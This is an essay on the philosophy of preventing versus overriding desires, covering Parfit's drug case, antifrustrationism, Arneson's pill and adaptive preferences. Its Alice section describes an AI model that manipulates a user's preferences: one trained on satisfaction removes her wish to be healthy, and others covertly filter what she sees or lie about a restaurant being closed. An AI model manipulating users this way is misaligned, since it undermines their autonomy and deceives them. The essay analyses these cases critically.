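# Preventing a desire from forming and overriding a desire already held

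## What it means to prevent a desire and to override one

To prevent a desire is to act so that another person never forms a desire they would otherwise have formed. To override a desire is to act knowingly against one that another person already holds. Parents prevent a desire when they keep sweets out of the house so that a toddler never gets a taste for them, and they override one when they refuse sweets to a child who is already asking for them. Governments do both, preventing desires for a product by restricting its advertising and overriding them by banning its sale. AI systems can also do both, since they choose much of what people see and carry out or decline people's requests.

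People disagree about whether preventing a desire or overriding one is worse. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because real cases of the two tend to differ in other ways too. Either is also easy to confuse with removing a desire, which means causing a person to lose a desire they already have.

### Desires and what satisfies them

A desire is what philosophers call a pro-attitude, a state of mind that favours something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge if she can't, and find her thoughts drifting back to it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire (the most common answer is the disposition to act), but they mostly agree on which examples are desires. A preference is slightly different because it ranks one thing above another.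 *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a comparison between desires.

On most theories a desire aims at a state of affairs. Nora's desire is satisfied if she drinks a cup of tea soon, and frustrated if she doesn't. Neither word describes a feeling. If someone slips Nora a convincing substitute, she will be content and her desire will still be frustrated. Birks and Douglas (2017), in *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, go a step further and hold that a desire can be frustrated after it has disappeared. If Andrew wants at noon to drink tea at one o'clock, and somebody makes sure that by one he has no tea and no longer wants any, his noon desire was frustrated all the same. (They use "frustrate" only for intentional acts, which is narrower than ordinary usage.)

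People also have higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the ability to form them is what makes us persons. Someone may want to shout at a drunk in the street and also want not to act on that urge. Franklin and colleagues add another kind, desires about how one's desires are changed, which matters a good deal here. A person might be happy to lose a taste for cigarettes by reading about lung disease but furious to lose it through subliminal messages.

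Autonomy means governing one's life by desires and values one can regard as one's own. Birks and Douglas distinguish autonomy of action, which concerns what a person does, from autonomy of thought, which concerns how a person forms and keeps their desires. Refusing someone something they want affects their autonomy of action, while tampering with the desire itself seems to affect both kinds.

### Alice and her assistant

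*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model of AI systems whose users' preferences change. It begins with a story about Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

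In a slightly adapted version of the story, the assistant has four options. It could spend the preceding weeks hiding burger adverts and restaurant suggestions from Alice so that the craving never arises. It could wait for the craving and then talk her out of it. It could also refuse her order, or place it.

| What the assistant does | Who is left with an unmet want | Whether Alice can notice and object | Whether she can undo it |
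|---|---|---|---|
| Filters what she sees (preventing) | Nobody, as far as fast food goes | Only if she knows about the filter | Yes, once she finds out, though her tastes may have settled by then |
| Talks her out of the craving (removing) | Nobody now; the craving she had went unsatisfied | Yes, she hears the argument | Yes, she can think again |
| Refuses the order (overriding) | Alice, now | Yes, at once | Yes, by ordering some other way |
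| Places the order | Alice as she was when she gave the first instruction | Yes | Not after she has eaten |

Several cells in the table depend on details of the case. If the assistant announced its filter, Alice could object to it as easily as to a refusal. A refusal is easy to get around only while there are other ways to order. If every restaurant took orders through the same assistant, refusing would be much more serious.

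The filter also may not prevent a desire from forming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire distinguishes occurrent desires, which are playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which stay in the background until something activates them. Alice presumably liked burgers before she made her resolution. If she still has a standing desire for them, the filter only keeps it inactive, and an assistant that knows this is acting against a desire she holds, which is a quiet form of overriding. Some philosophers reply that standing desires are only dispositions to generate real ones, and on that view the filter does prevent a desire. The clearest examples of prevention involve a person who never had the taste.

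In a second version of the story, Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training it learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than nagging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying. The assistant gives her what she asks for, but it also removes her desire to be healthy.

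### When interference counts as paternalism

If the assistant filters or refuses for Alice's own good, the natural complaint is that it is being paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act or omission is paternalistic towards someone when it meets three conditions: it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

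The condition about consent can be met even if the person never objects. Dworkin points out that someone may be unaware of what is going on and so neither consent nor refuse, which means a hidden filter can count. It is harder to say whether the filter interferes with Alice's liberty or autonomy at all, because she can still order whatever she likes. Dworkin has the same doubt about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband she fears may be suicidal. A test from the entry's discussion of nudges (changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open) seems useful here. An influence limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working. By this test, Alice has lost little if she would laugh and leave the filter on. If she would switch it off in anger, she has lost something even if she never finds out about it.

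Other definitions of paternalism cover the filter more easily. The definition in Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty, and it includes manipulation generally.

### Holding the means fixed

A secret filter differs from an honest refusal in being both preventive and secret, so either difference could explain why it looks sinister by comparison. Birks and Douglas use a set of cases about a cup of tea to show how much the means can matter. Beata thinks caffeine is bad for Andrew. In one case she pours his tea into a plant pot. In another she releases a spray that extinguishes his desire to drink it. They suspect that many people would judge the spray worse in one respect, and a tempting explanation is that changing a person's desire is worse than changing their surroundings. They compare this with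 interference with the body, where operating on someone without consent is typically worse than locking them in a room.

That explanation fails in another case. Betty correctly tells Andy that tea is bad for him, he takes this as a conclusive reason, and his desire fades. She has removed a desire, as the spray did, but what she did seems no worse than pouring the tea away. The difference can't be that Betty went through Andy's senses and the spray did not, because hypnosis also goes through the senses and still seems objectionable. Birks and Douglas conclude that what matters is whether the change engages the person's autonomous thinking.

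They then weaken even this by suggesting, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that autonomy may have no value of its own when a person uses it to sustain a desire that is bad all things considered. They think desires for fatty food may often be bad in this way because the harm to health outweighs the pleasure. On that view, using the spray to remove Alice's craving might be no worse than throwing away her burger. They concede that whoever holds the spray may misjudge which desires are bad or damage good ones. These risks would matter a lot for an assistant that acts on millions of people.

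Birks and Douglas write about desires that already exist, but their method can also be used to compare preventing a desire with overriding one. The comparison should use the same means for both. If the assistant uses deception, it could hide burger adverts while assuring Alice that she is seeing everything, or it could wait for her to order and falsely tell her that the restaurant is closed. Both are bad, but after the lie about the restaurant she still wants a burger and can look for one elsewhere, whereas the hidden filter leaves her with no desire to pursue. If the assistant is open, it could tell Alice that it has turned off food adverts and show her the switch, or it could refuse her order and explain why. Here preventing seems no worse than overriding, and is probably kinder. A good part of the apparent difference between preventing and overriding therefore seems to come from whether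 the assistant acts openly.

Some means of preventing a desire have no close equivalent for overriding one, and vice versa. True information can stop a desire from forming, or remove one, but it cannot override one, because after hearing the facts Alice either stops wanting the burger or still wants it and remains free to order it. Freezing her payment card easily overrides her desire, but it is hard to see how anyone could force a person not to start wanting something without a tool like Beata's spray. Because overriding typically involves obstruction and preventing often involves information or a change of scenery, everyday examples tend to make preventing look gentler than it would if both used similar means.

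### Two opposed starting points

Even when the means are the same, people start from opposite intuitions. One is that preventing a desire is milder than overriding it, because nobody ends up frustrated. The desire-fulfilment theory of well-being supports this intuition. In its simplest form, as Heathwood states it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what they want is good in itself for people, and not getting it is bad in itself for them. Under this theory, if the assistant refuses Alice's order, her frustrated desire counts against her well-being, which would not happen if she had never had the craving.

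The opposite intuition is that preventing a desire is worse than overriding one, because prevention shapes the person and leaves no one to complain. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin once described liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires. In a later passage quoted by Mises Daily, he saw the problem with this: if freedom depended on satisfied desires, one could make people freer by eliminating their desires. The social theorist Steven Lukes makes a related point about power in a 1974 book discussed in the essay *Lukes on power* (2010). Political scientists had looked for power in open conflicts, asking who got their way. Lukes replied that "the most effective and insidious use of power" is to stop such conflicts from arising. Alice would have a grievance and somebody to argue with if she were refused, but not if a filter had kept her desire from forming.

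Both intuitions have problems. The mild view has trouble explaining what is wrong with the tea spray, which also leaves nobody wanting tea. When a reader of AskPhilosophers (2008) asked whether influencing people's desires is immoral in the way that frustrating those desires is, the philosopher David Brink answered that many would care about how we treat people as well as about their welfare, and would recognise a duty to respect them. The grave view may condemn too much, since every school, kitchen and shop window affects what people come to want, and most of this influence is innocent. It also raises a problem of evidence, because if no one complains, an outsider has to show that the contented person has interests that conflict with the arrangement. Lukes accepts that such claims must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute.

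### What Alice asked for

Alice's first instruction complicates both intuitions, because anyone who refuses her is doing what she once wanted. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, discusses a nearly identical request. A man who knows he breaks his resolutions may ask a friend to refuse his later requests, as Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. Dworkin thinks the crew have fairly good grounds for refusing Odysseus even if he claims to have changed his mind, because he wanted protection from that kind of change.

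Alice's case is weaker than Odysseus's. He knew what would change his mind and roughly when the effect would pass, while Alice's resolution has no end date, and she may simply have reconsidered. Ben-Moshe describes a harder case, in which the person never asked anyone to refuse him. Mr. R. told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later a riding accident paralysed him from the neck down, and within days, with full decisional capacity, he asked the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. An intern wanted to deny the request, arguing that the trauma had cut him off from his long-held values. Ben-Moshe holds that interference is easier to justify when it appeals to the person's own values than when it imposes someone else's, but still classes it as paternalism. Ben-Moshe also grants that nobody can know for certain that a person's past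 judgments reveal who they really are. Alice falls between the two men, because she did ask for refusals, which Mr. R. never did, but her change of mind has no cause as clear as the Sirens' song.

Alice's instruction expressed a higher-order desire about what should happen when a craving came, not a desire to have no cravings. An assistant that refuses her order is doing what she told it to do. One that filters her surroundings for weeks serves the same goal by a method she never mentioned, and she may have views about that method. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak higher-order desire should not automatically outweigh a strong ordinary one, so her instruction alone does not establish that the assistant should refuse. But the assistant can claim at least some consent from Alice for overriding a craving, and it would need separate consent to prevent one.

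## Parfit's addictive drug and the value of a desire that never forms

Preventing a desire seems milder than overriding one mainly because prevention leaves nobody frustrated. But a person who never forms a desire also never has it satisfied. If it is good for people to want things and get them, preventing a desire deprives them of that good, even though they will never miss it. Philosophers have mostly approached this by asking whether it benefits people to give them a new desire along with the means to satisfy it.

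### Two favours nobody asked for

In the best-known case, from *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become extremely painful if you had to wait more than an hour. He will keep you amply supplied, so you will never have to wait that long. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

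Parfit uses the case against what he calls summative theories of well-being, which assign a positive number to each satisfied desire and a negative number to each frustrated one, in proportion to its strength, and add them up. You would presumably rather not be an addict and would keep regretting that you became one, but these desires may be much weaker than the morning cravings. Suppose each craving has a strength of 10 and your wish to be free of the drug, counted once a day, has a strength of 2. Each day then adds 10 and subtracts 2, so on these theories you are 2,920 points better off after a year. Parfit finds this implausible. He thinks it is in no way better for you to have and satisfy these cravings, and if he is right, someone who prevented the injection would have deprived you of nothing.

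*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) discusses Parfit's case alongside a shorter one, by the philosopher Christoph Fehige, that doesn't involve addiction. Someone paints the tree closest to Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige expects people to say that this does her no favour.

Parfit considers two ways to fix the summative theories. The first is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. This excludes the addict's cravings, but it also excludes the strong desire of someone in agony not to be in that state, because they would prefer not to have that desire. The revised theory therefore implies that agony can't be bad for them. The second is to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You took the cravings into account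 when you formed your global preference against being an addict, so they aren't counted again.

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that this morning's injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it is unclear why your desire for it isn't global. The suggestion also helps little with Kate, who may have no opinion on whether to have wishes about trees.

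### Whether a new satisfied desire is a benefit

Dietz calls the two sides of this dispute the proactive and reactive views. On the proactive view, people benefit from acquiring new desires that will be satisfied. On the reactive view, the only way to benefit people is to satisfy desires they already have, in some sense of "already". The political theorist Brian Barry supplied a slogan for the reactive view in 1989: its supporters are "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires."

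The proactive view gets most of its appeal from ordinary kindnesses. If a friend introduces you to a dish or a hobby that you come to love, the friend seems to have done you some good, and Heathwood argues that Parfit's drug is a case of this sort. You want the injection strongly, you know when you are getting it, and you go on wanting it while it happens. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, so by his own account the injections must be pleasant. The word "addiction" is also misleading, since psychologists reserve it for habits that cause distress or harm, and this one causes neither. The case then looks much like craving a coffee every morning and always getting it. You still wish you weren't hooked, but Heathwood compares this to a severe religious upbringing that leaves someone with an aversion to innocent pleasures. It would be best to lose the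 aversion, but failing that, one may as well enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

This seems to defeat the drug case, but it does less against Kate's, because she may never learn what colour the tree is, and then there is no pleasure to appeal to. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a different argument that could help there. It distinguishes being genuinely attracted to something from merely being disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on every radio he saw, with no interest in hearing anything. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying an urge like that benefits nobody, and if Parfit's addict injects himself in the same joyless way, the drug doesn't benefit him either.

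Another of Heathwood's examples, adapted from Fred Feldman, compares a desire that forms and is satisfied with one that never forms. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by one. In the second version of the day, she overhears nothing and the thought never occurs to her. The first day contains an extra satisfied desire, and a strong one if we measure strength by what she would choose or pay, yet it is no better for her than the second. Heathwood explains this by saying that she can't feel anything about such a remote possibility. If that is right, keeping someone from acquiring a joyless compulsion or an idle wish deprives them of nothing, while keeping them from discovering jazz may deprive them of a good deal. Kate's case then depends on whether the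 pill makes the red tree appeal to her or only makes her disposed to have it painted.

Two further arguments support the proactive view. First, giving someone a new desire that will be frustrated seems to harm them, and if it does, it is awkward to deny that giving them one that will be satisfied benefits them. Second, the view can explain why death is bad for people who have no particular plans. Dietz mentions a newborn, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover, none of whom has significant desires about the distant future. The proactive view implies that by dying they would lose all the satisfied desires they were going to have, while on the reactive view it is hard to see what they would lose. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that preventing desires is harmless, since a newborn's death prevents nearly every desire the child would have formed.

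Supporters of the reactive view point out that we are supposed to make our beliefs fit the world and make the world fit our desires. Adopting desires that the world already satisfies seems like cheating, much as it would be cheating to rearrange the world to make one's beliefs true. The philosopher Connie Rosati adds that what is good for people should suit them as they are. If a hypnotist, a mad neurosurgeon or a religious sect makes someone care about new things, she may get those things, but she "has been made to fit them". Dietz thinks the reactive view is also more faithful to the idea that a person's good depends on what that person cares about. On the proactive view, satisfied desires are goods that everyone should collect, whether or not they want more of them.

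Rosati's examples all involve nasty methods such as hypnosis, though, and a friend can also create a desire in you by taking you to a concert. Some of the resistance to created desires may be resistance to the means used to create them. Birks and Douglas found the same difficulty in the cases about tea.

### Fehige's alternative

Fehige avoids the dispute through antifrustrationism, the view that a frustrated desire is bad for someone, but a satisfied desire is no better than having no desire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a page on open research questions, quotes him as writing, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

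The philosopher Peter Singer has described this view as a debit model. Creating an unsatisfied desire enters a debit in a moral ledger, and satisfying the desire only cancels the debit. Painting the tree and giving Kate the pill therefore leaves her where she started. But if she already has the wish and the tree is still green, painting it helps her. On this view, with the same invented numbers, Parfit's drug makes you worse off by 730 points a year, because the satisfied cravings add nothing and your wish to be free of them still counts against your well-being.

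Antifrustrationism has consequences that most people won't accept. It implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for the person than never having been born, and that a single frustrated desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this, and so does the pessimist philosopher David Benatar. Dietz doubts that people drawn to a reactive view should follow them, because the worry about hypnotists and pills doesn't suggest that a life can at best be neutral. Dietz also argues that antifrustrationism isn't a reactive view, because it treats frustration as bad regardless of what the person cares about, much as a hedonist might treat pain as bad and deny that pleasure is good.

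### The hypnotist and the bystander

Anyone who wants to keep the reactive view without Fehige's pessimism has to explain which desires count. Dietz sets two tests for any such explanation, using the example of a hypnotist who is about to make a woman want a copy of the medieval French epic *The Song of Roland*.

Dietz calls the first test Post-Acquisition Benefit. Once the woman wants the book, getting it benefits her, whatever we think of the hypnosis. The second, Bystander Benefit, concerns someone who can't stop the hypnotist but knows what he will do. If the bystander orders the book now, so that it arrives just when she has begun to want it, that benefits her too. Both claims ought to appeal to people who hold the reactive view, because she wants the book or is going to want it. But if she benefits whenever a created desire is satisfied, it seems to follow that creating a desire and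 then satisfying it would be good for her, which the reactive view denies.

Antifrustrationism passes both tests because getting the book always cancels a debit. The other proposals Dietz considers still count satisfaction as a real good and restrict which desires matter.

One could exclude desires that arose in the wrong way, such as through hypnosis or infomercials, or as adaptive preferences, which people form in response to a narrow set of options. This restriction fails the first test because it implies that the hypnotised woman gains nothing from having the book she longs for. It also still treats desires with respectable origins as worth accumulating, as the friend with the new hobby does, whereas on the reactive view accumulating desires can't be a benefit.

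Another proposal excludes merely possible desires and judges every possible life by the desires the person actually has. This has some surprisingly good results. If nobody hypnotises the woman, then hypnotising her would not have made her better off. If somebody does, the book benefits her but the hypnosis does not, because her actual desire would also have been satisfied in a world where she received the book and never wanted it. But it is hard to believe that she would have benefited from a book she had no interest in. The philosopher Eden Lin points out that the theory could even count someone as well off in a world where all the desires they had there were frustrated. The hypnotist would also still be right that she will receive a benefit if he goes ahead and none if he doesn't.

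Counting only the desires a person has at the time of the judgment fails the second test, because the woman doesn't yet want the book when the bystander orders it. It also implies that saving for old age does you no good if you don't care about old age now. Asking what she would want after informed reflection doesn't help either. Her reflective self might reject the new desire before the hypnosis, but there is no reason to think it would afterwards.

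Dietz's own best attempt counts a desire, from a given person's point of view, only if its existence doesn't depend on what that person now does. The hypnotist, who can still refrain, should ignore the desire he might create. The bystander, who can't affect it, should count it, and so should the hypnotist once he has hypnotized the woman. This gives the right answer in both tests, but it makes how well the woman's life goes depend on who is asking and when. If she has no control over the hypnosis, she should regard it as a benefit to her, even though the hypnotist should not. Dietz calls this "a weird kind of paternalism".

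Another reason to be uneasy about applying this proposal to prevention is that it would entitle anyone who can prevent a desire to ignore what satisfying it would have been worth. People with more power over what others come to want would therefore need to take fewer of those wants into account.

### A ledger for one desire

To see what these views imply about preventing and overriding, suppose a single desire of strength 1 would have formed and been satisfied if everybody had left it alone. The loss from preventing it is the value of the desire satisfied minus the value of the desire absent, and the loss from overriding it is the value of the desire satisfied minus the value of the desire frustrated.

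| View | Satisfied | Frustrated | Absent | Cost of preventing | Cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Antifrustrationist | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

On both views, overriding a desire is a greater loss than preventing it, by one point, because both put a frustrated desire one point below an absent one. They disagree about whether preventing the desire is a loss at all. On Dietz's choice-relative proposal, the person who could prevent the desire counts its prevention as a loss of 0, since the desire doesn't count from that perspective, while anyone who overrides it later counts a loss of 2. This version of the reactive view therefore makes the gap between preventing and overriding wider than either of the other views does.

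On the proactive view, overriding a desire is not always worse than preventing one. Preventing a desire of strength 3 loses 3 points, while overriding one of strength 1 loses only 2, so it would be worse to keep a child from discovering the great passion of her life than to refuse her an ice cream she wants. Preventing many weak desires can also be worse than overriding a single desire. Neither is possible on antifrustrationism, because preventing any number of desires loses no points.

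Much depends on the assumption that the desire would have been satisfied. Suppose a boy is about to set his heart on becoming a professional footballer, and let *p* be the chance that he will succeed. On the proactive view, the expected value of letting the desire form is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only if his chance is better than even. On antifrustrationism it is *p* − 1, which is negative unless he is certain to succeed, so it would be better to prevent any desire that carries a risk of disappointment. Neither result is very attractive as advice to parents. Both calculations leave out the fun of playing football and the other desires the boy would satisfy along the way. Still, because most ambitious desires are never satisfied, the proactive view seems to favour fewer new desires than one might first think.

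Removing a desire is harder to assess. If a desire can be frustrated after it has disappeared, as Birks and Douglas hold, removing one and leaving it unmet is as bad as overriding it. If desires stop counting when they disappear, removing one is no worse than preventing it.

### Wanting to stay open to new interests

In the cases so far, the person has had no view about whether the desire forms. But people also have desires about what they will come to want. Suppose Lena wants to remain open to new interests. Her friends think she is busy enough, so they make sure she never hears about a choir she would have joined and loved. They have prevented a desire to sing from forming. If doing so has also stopped her from remaining open to new interests, they have frustrated a desire she already holds.

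Let *h* be the strength of Lena's desire to stay open. On the proactive view, her friends' action now has a badness of 1 for the missing desire to sing plus 2*h* for the frustrated desire to stay open. Letting her discover the choir and then refusing her a place would have a badness of 2, assuming that this leaves her openness intact, since she did find a new interest and was only unable to pursue it. Preventing the desire is therefore worse than overriding it when *h* is greater than 1/2. On antifrustrationism, preventing has a badness of *h* and overriding has a badness of 1, so preventing is worse only if she cares about staying open more than she would have cared about singing.

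One missed choir probably doesn't close anyone to new interests. The calculation fits better when people prevent desires systematically, as parents might if they arranged for a child to meet only one kind of music, one kind of work and one kind of person. Parfit distinguishes two theories that disagree about whether a desire can be frustrated without the person knowing. The Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about their own life, including the desire not to be deceived, which is frustrated even if the person never finds out. Lena's desire to stay open is of the same kind, so on this theory a secret arrangement harms her. Preference-Hedonism counts only preferences about features of one's present life that one can detect by introspection. On that theory, if Lena's friends kept their secret well, they would not have frustrated any preference that counts.

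If Lena's friends knew how she felt, they overrode one of her desires by preventing another from forming. One act can therefore do both, and a person can object to prevention on the same grounds as to any other refusal of what they want. Higher-order desires can also favour prevention. A former gambler may want never to develop a taste for poker, and the passer-by who stops Parfit's injection satisfies a desire you already have.

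### Arneson's pill and bare persons

The philosopher Richard Arneson devised a case in which created desires must be weighed against much more than a wish to be drug-free. He imagines himself married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Somebody offers him a pill that will make all these desires disappear. In Arneson's original, he would then desire only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. In the slightly altered version that St. Jules discusses in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, he would leave everyone he loves and spend his days happily reading about science. His life is already going very well, but the pill would raise his lifetime well-being further, even after counting the loss of what he used to want.

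A theory that just adds up satisfaction implies that taking the pill is better for Arneson. John Rawls objected in 1982 that such theories turn us into "bare persons", who are "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and would abandon their loyalties for a life with more overall satisfaction. St. Jules accepts the reply that some people may be content to be bare persons. If Arneson cares more about his total well-being than about Sam and the rest, the pill may be better for him. If he doesn't, St. Jules thinks the pill is worse for him, because it is worse according to the attitudes he has or would have had without it.

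St. Jules calls views of this kind preference-affecting. They count the frustration of Arneson's original desires against the pill and do not let new desires that the pill creates make up for it. On the proactive view, someone who overrides one of your desires, a loss of 2 on the ledger, could fully make up for it by giving you two new desires of the same strength and satisfying them. A preference-affecting view rules this out, so it treats preventing a desire as harmless unless that affects other desires, but treats overriding one as a loss that new satisfactions cannot offset.

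A natural objection is that people often misjudge what is good for them, particularly by neglecting their future desires, and that Arneson is doing just that. He would, after all, be glad afterwards that he took the pill. St. Jules replies that someone who fails to save for old age neglects desires that they are going to have, whereas Arneson, if he refuses, will never have the desires he is accused of neglecting. As for being glad afterwards, a second pill could restore his old attachments, and he might then judge that taking the first was a mistake. (Which self should have the final say becomes a practical problem in life-changing choices.)

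Arneson himself thought the two sets of desires might be too different to compare. He wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules finds this unsatisfying because we would then have no reason to stop somebody from slipping the friend the pill. St. Jules answers the objection that no such pill exists by saying that it may well become possible to reprogram artificial minds in this way.

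Preference-affecting views still need a rule for which desires count, which brings back Dietz's difficulties. St. Jules mentions versions that count only desires that exist now, others that count only desires that will exist whatever we choose, and others that also count desires whose existence depends on our choice. The first kind faces the problem about saving for old age, and the second is close to Dietz's choice-relative proposal. St. Jules prefers the third and leans towards judging by actual desires, though that approach has to account for the book that benefits a woman who never wanted it. A compromise would count new satisfactions but let them justify a change only if they exceeded the old ones by a large margin. St. Jules rejects this as still imposing too much on people. The compromise does explain why we want children to outgrow some of their desires but don't want to replace their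 parents' attachments with ones that would bring more satisfaction.

### From welfare to what is permissible

Heathwood accepts the conclusion that Rawls found objectionable. In a similar case, a billionaire offers you a Brand-New Life, with a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, but the offer includes a complacency pill that will gradually make you want them. You can never return to your old life. Heathwood believes that the new life would be better for you, but he would decline it anyway, and he thinks declining does not seem irrational. A theory of what is good for people doesn't by itself imply anything about what they have reason to do.

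Dale Dorsey proposes a reason a person might have to refuse. On his account, the prudent choice is the one that promotes what you want independently of that choice. Someone with Olympic ambitions should therefore pursue them with mixed success instead of taking a pill that would leave him happily competent at shuffleboard, even though the pill would make him better off. Dorsey says it would be "a terrible tragedy" to be content with shuffleboard. Dietz replies that if it would be a tragedy for him, then it presumably makes him worse off, so the case doesn't show that prudence can require a choice that is worse for a person's welfare. Dietz does allow for reasons of other kinds, such as being true to oneself and respecting another person's autonomy, but thinks a large enough gain in welfare would outweigh them.

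In common moral judgment, an act's effect on welfare does not settle whether it is wrong. If Heathwood is right that the morning injections are good for you, it still seems that Parfit may not hold you down and inject you. Conversely, a neighbour who declines to lend you his car frustrates your desire, with the full loss of 2, but he has done nothing wrong, because it is his car. Fehige and Wessels (1998) are among the philosophers who disagree. In *Preferences*, the collection that contains Fehige's essay on antifrustrationism, they say they believe that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences", though they note that some of their contributors do not.

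St. Jules asks for whose sake we would observe such prohibitions if changing people's desires against their will really made their lives better. One possible answer is that people have a claim to decide certain things about their own lives, regardless of how well those lives go. Another, which St. Jules thinks is probably right in practice, is that ignoring consent tends to lead to worse outcomes and damages trust. Both answers are reasons against secretly preventing a desire, even if we count preventing it as no loss.

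Using the ledger also requires knowing what values to enter. Before overriding a desire, we can ask the person who holds it how much it matters and may get an informative answer. If we are preventing a desire, we have to guess whether it would have formed, how strong it would have been and whether it would have been satisfied, because nobody yet holds the desire who could correct us.

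## The fox and the grapes: wants that shrink to fit what is available

A lack of options can also keep people from wanting things, whether or not anyone planned it. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, opens *Sour grapes* (2016), a book chapter that first appeared in 1983, with La Fontaine's version. This fox is close to starving and the grapes look ripe, but he announces that they are too green and fit only for boors. La Fontaine ends by asking whether that wasn't better than complaining.

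Elster uses the fox to argue against the kind of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation, and it makes keeping the grapes from the fox hard to justify by appealing to his preferences. If people adapted without limit, any arrangement would satisfy them, and the theory would give no reason to choose one over another.

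The fox wants the grapes at first and then loses that desire. A cub that grew up under the same trellis without ever thinking of grapes as food would never form the desire. Elster's term covers both cases, but the difference matters when we try to work out whether something has gone wrong.

### Would the want come back?

Elster objects only to some ways of giving up on what one can't have. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to want less because they have a higher-order desire for desires that fit the world. Elster calls this character planning. In the fox, by contrast, a causal process he is unaware of relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. In one of the chapter's epigraphs, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

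A planner who has given up grapes knows what he gave up and why, so he can reconsider if someone leaves a ladder against the trellis. The fox thinks the grapes aren't worth eating, so he has no reason to look for a ladder.

Elster's test for adaptation is whether the want would return if the option did. Suppose a woman who prefers the country moves to a city and comes to prefer cities. If she would prefer the country again after moving back, she was adapting to wherever she lived, but if she would still prefer the city, she probably learned something about it. Elster also states a formal condition for autonomous preferences, which is that a change in the available options should never reverse a strict preference between two things. The fox violates this condition if he prefers grapes to going without when he can reach them, and the reverse when he can't. He would not violate it if he merely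 became indifferent.

This also gives Elster an answer to Berlin's problem that one could make people freer by eliminating their desires. He proposes to measure freedom by the number and importance of the things a person is free to do and autonomously wants to do, so eliminating a desire would not make anyone freer.

The test works less well when the desire never formed, because a desire that never existed can't return. We could ask instead whether the desire would form if the option became available, but that test is too broad. Parfit's addict would come to want injections if somebody supplied them, and nobody thinks the rest of us are deprived because we have no supply. We seem to need some view about whether the thing was worth wanting before we can say that preventing the desire was wrong.

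### Women who asked for nothing

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made adaptive preferences central to debates about poverty. Ingrid Robeyns's overview, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes them as a reason often given for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being. Sen and Nussbaum prefer to ask about capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be.

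Sen's most striking evidence comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5% described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Almost the whole gap came from "indifferent" health, which 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows reported. About 3% of each group called themselves ill. Widows in Bengal were among the most deprived people in the region, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Sen argues that they did not think of their own health as something to complain about. But this is a single old survey, and the widows may have been less willing to tell an interviewer that they were unwell.

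Sen's (1987) *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* gives a more general account of how this happens within families. If a woman sees her interests as inseparable from her family's, she may not notice that she gets less food or medical care than the men do. She may even help maintain the arrangement. Sen warns against taking a lack of protest as evidence of equality.

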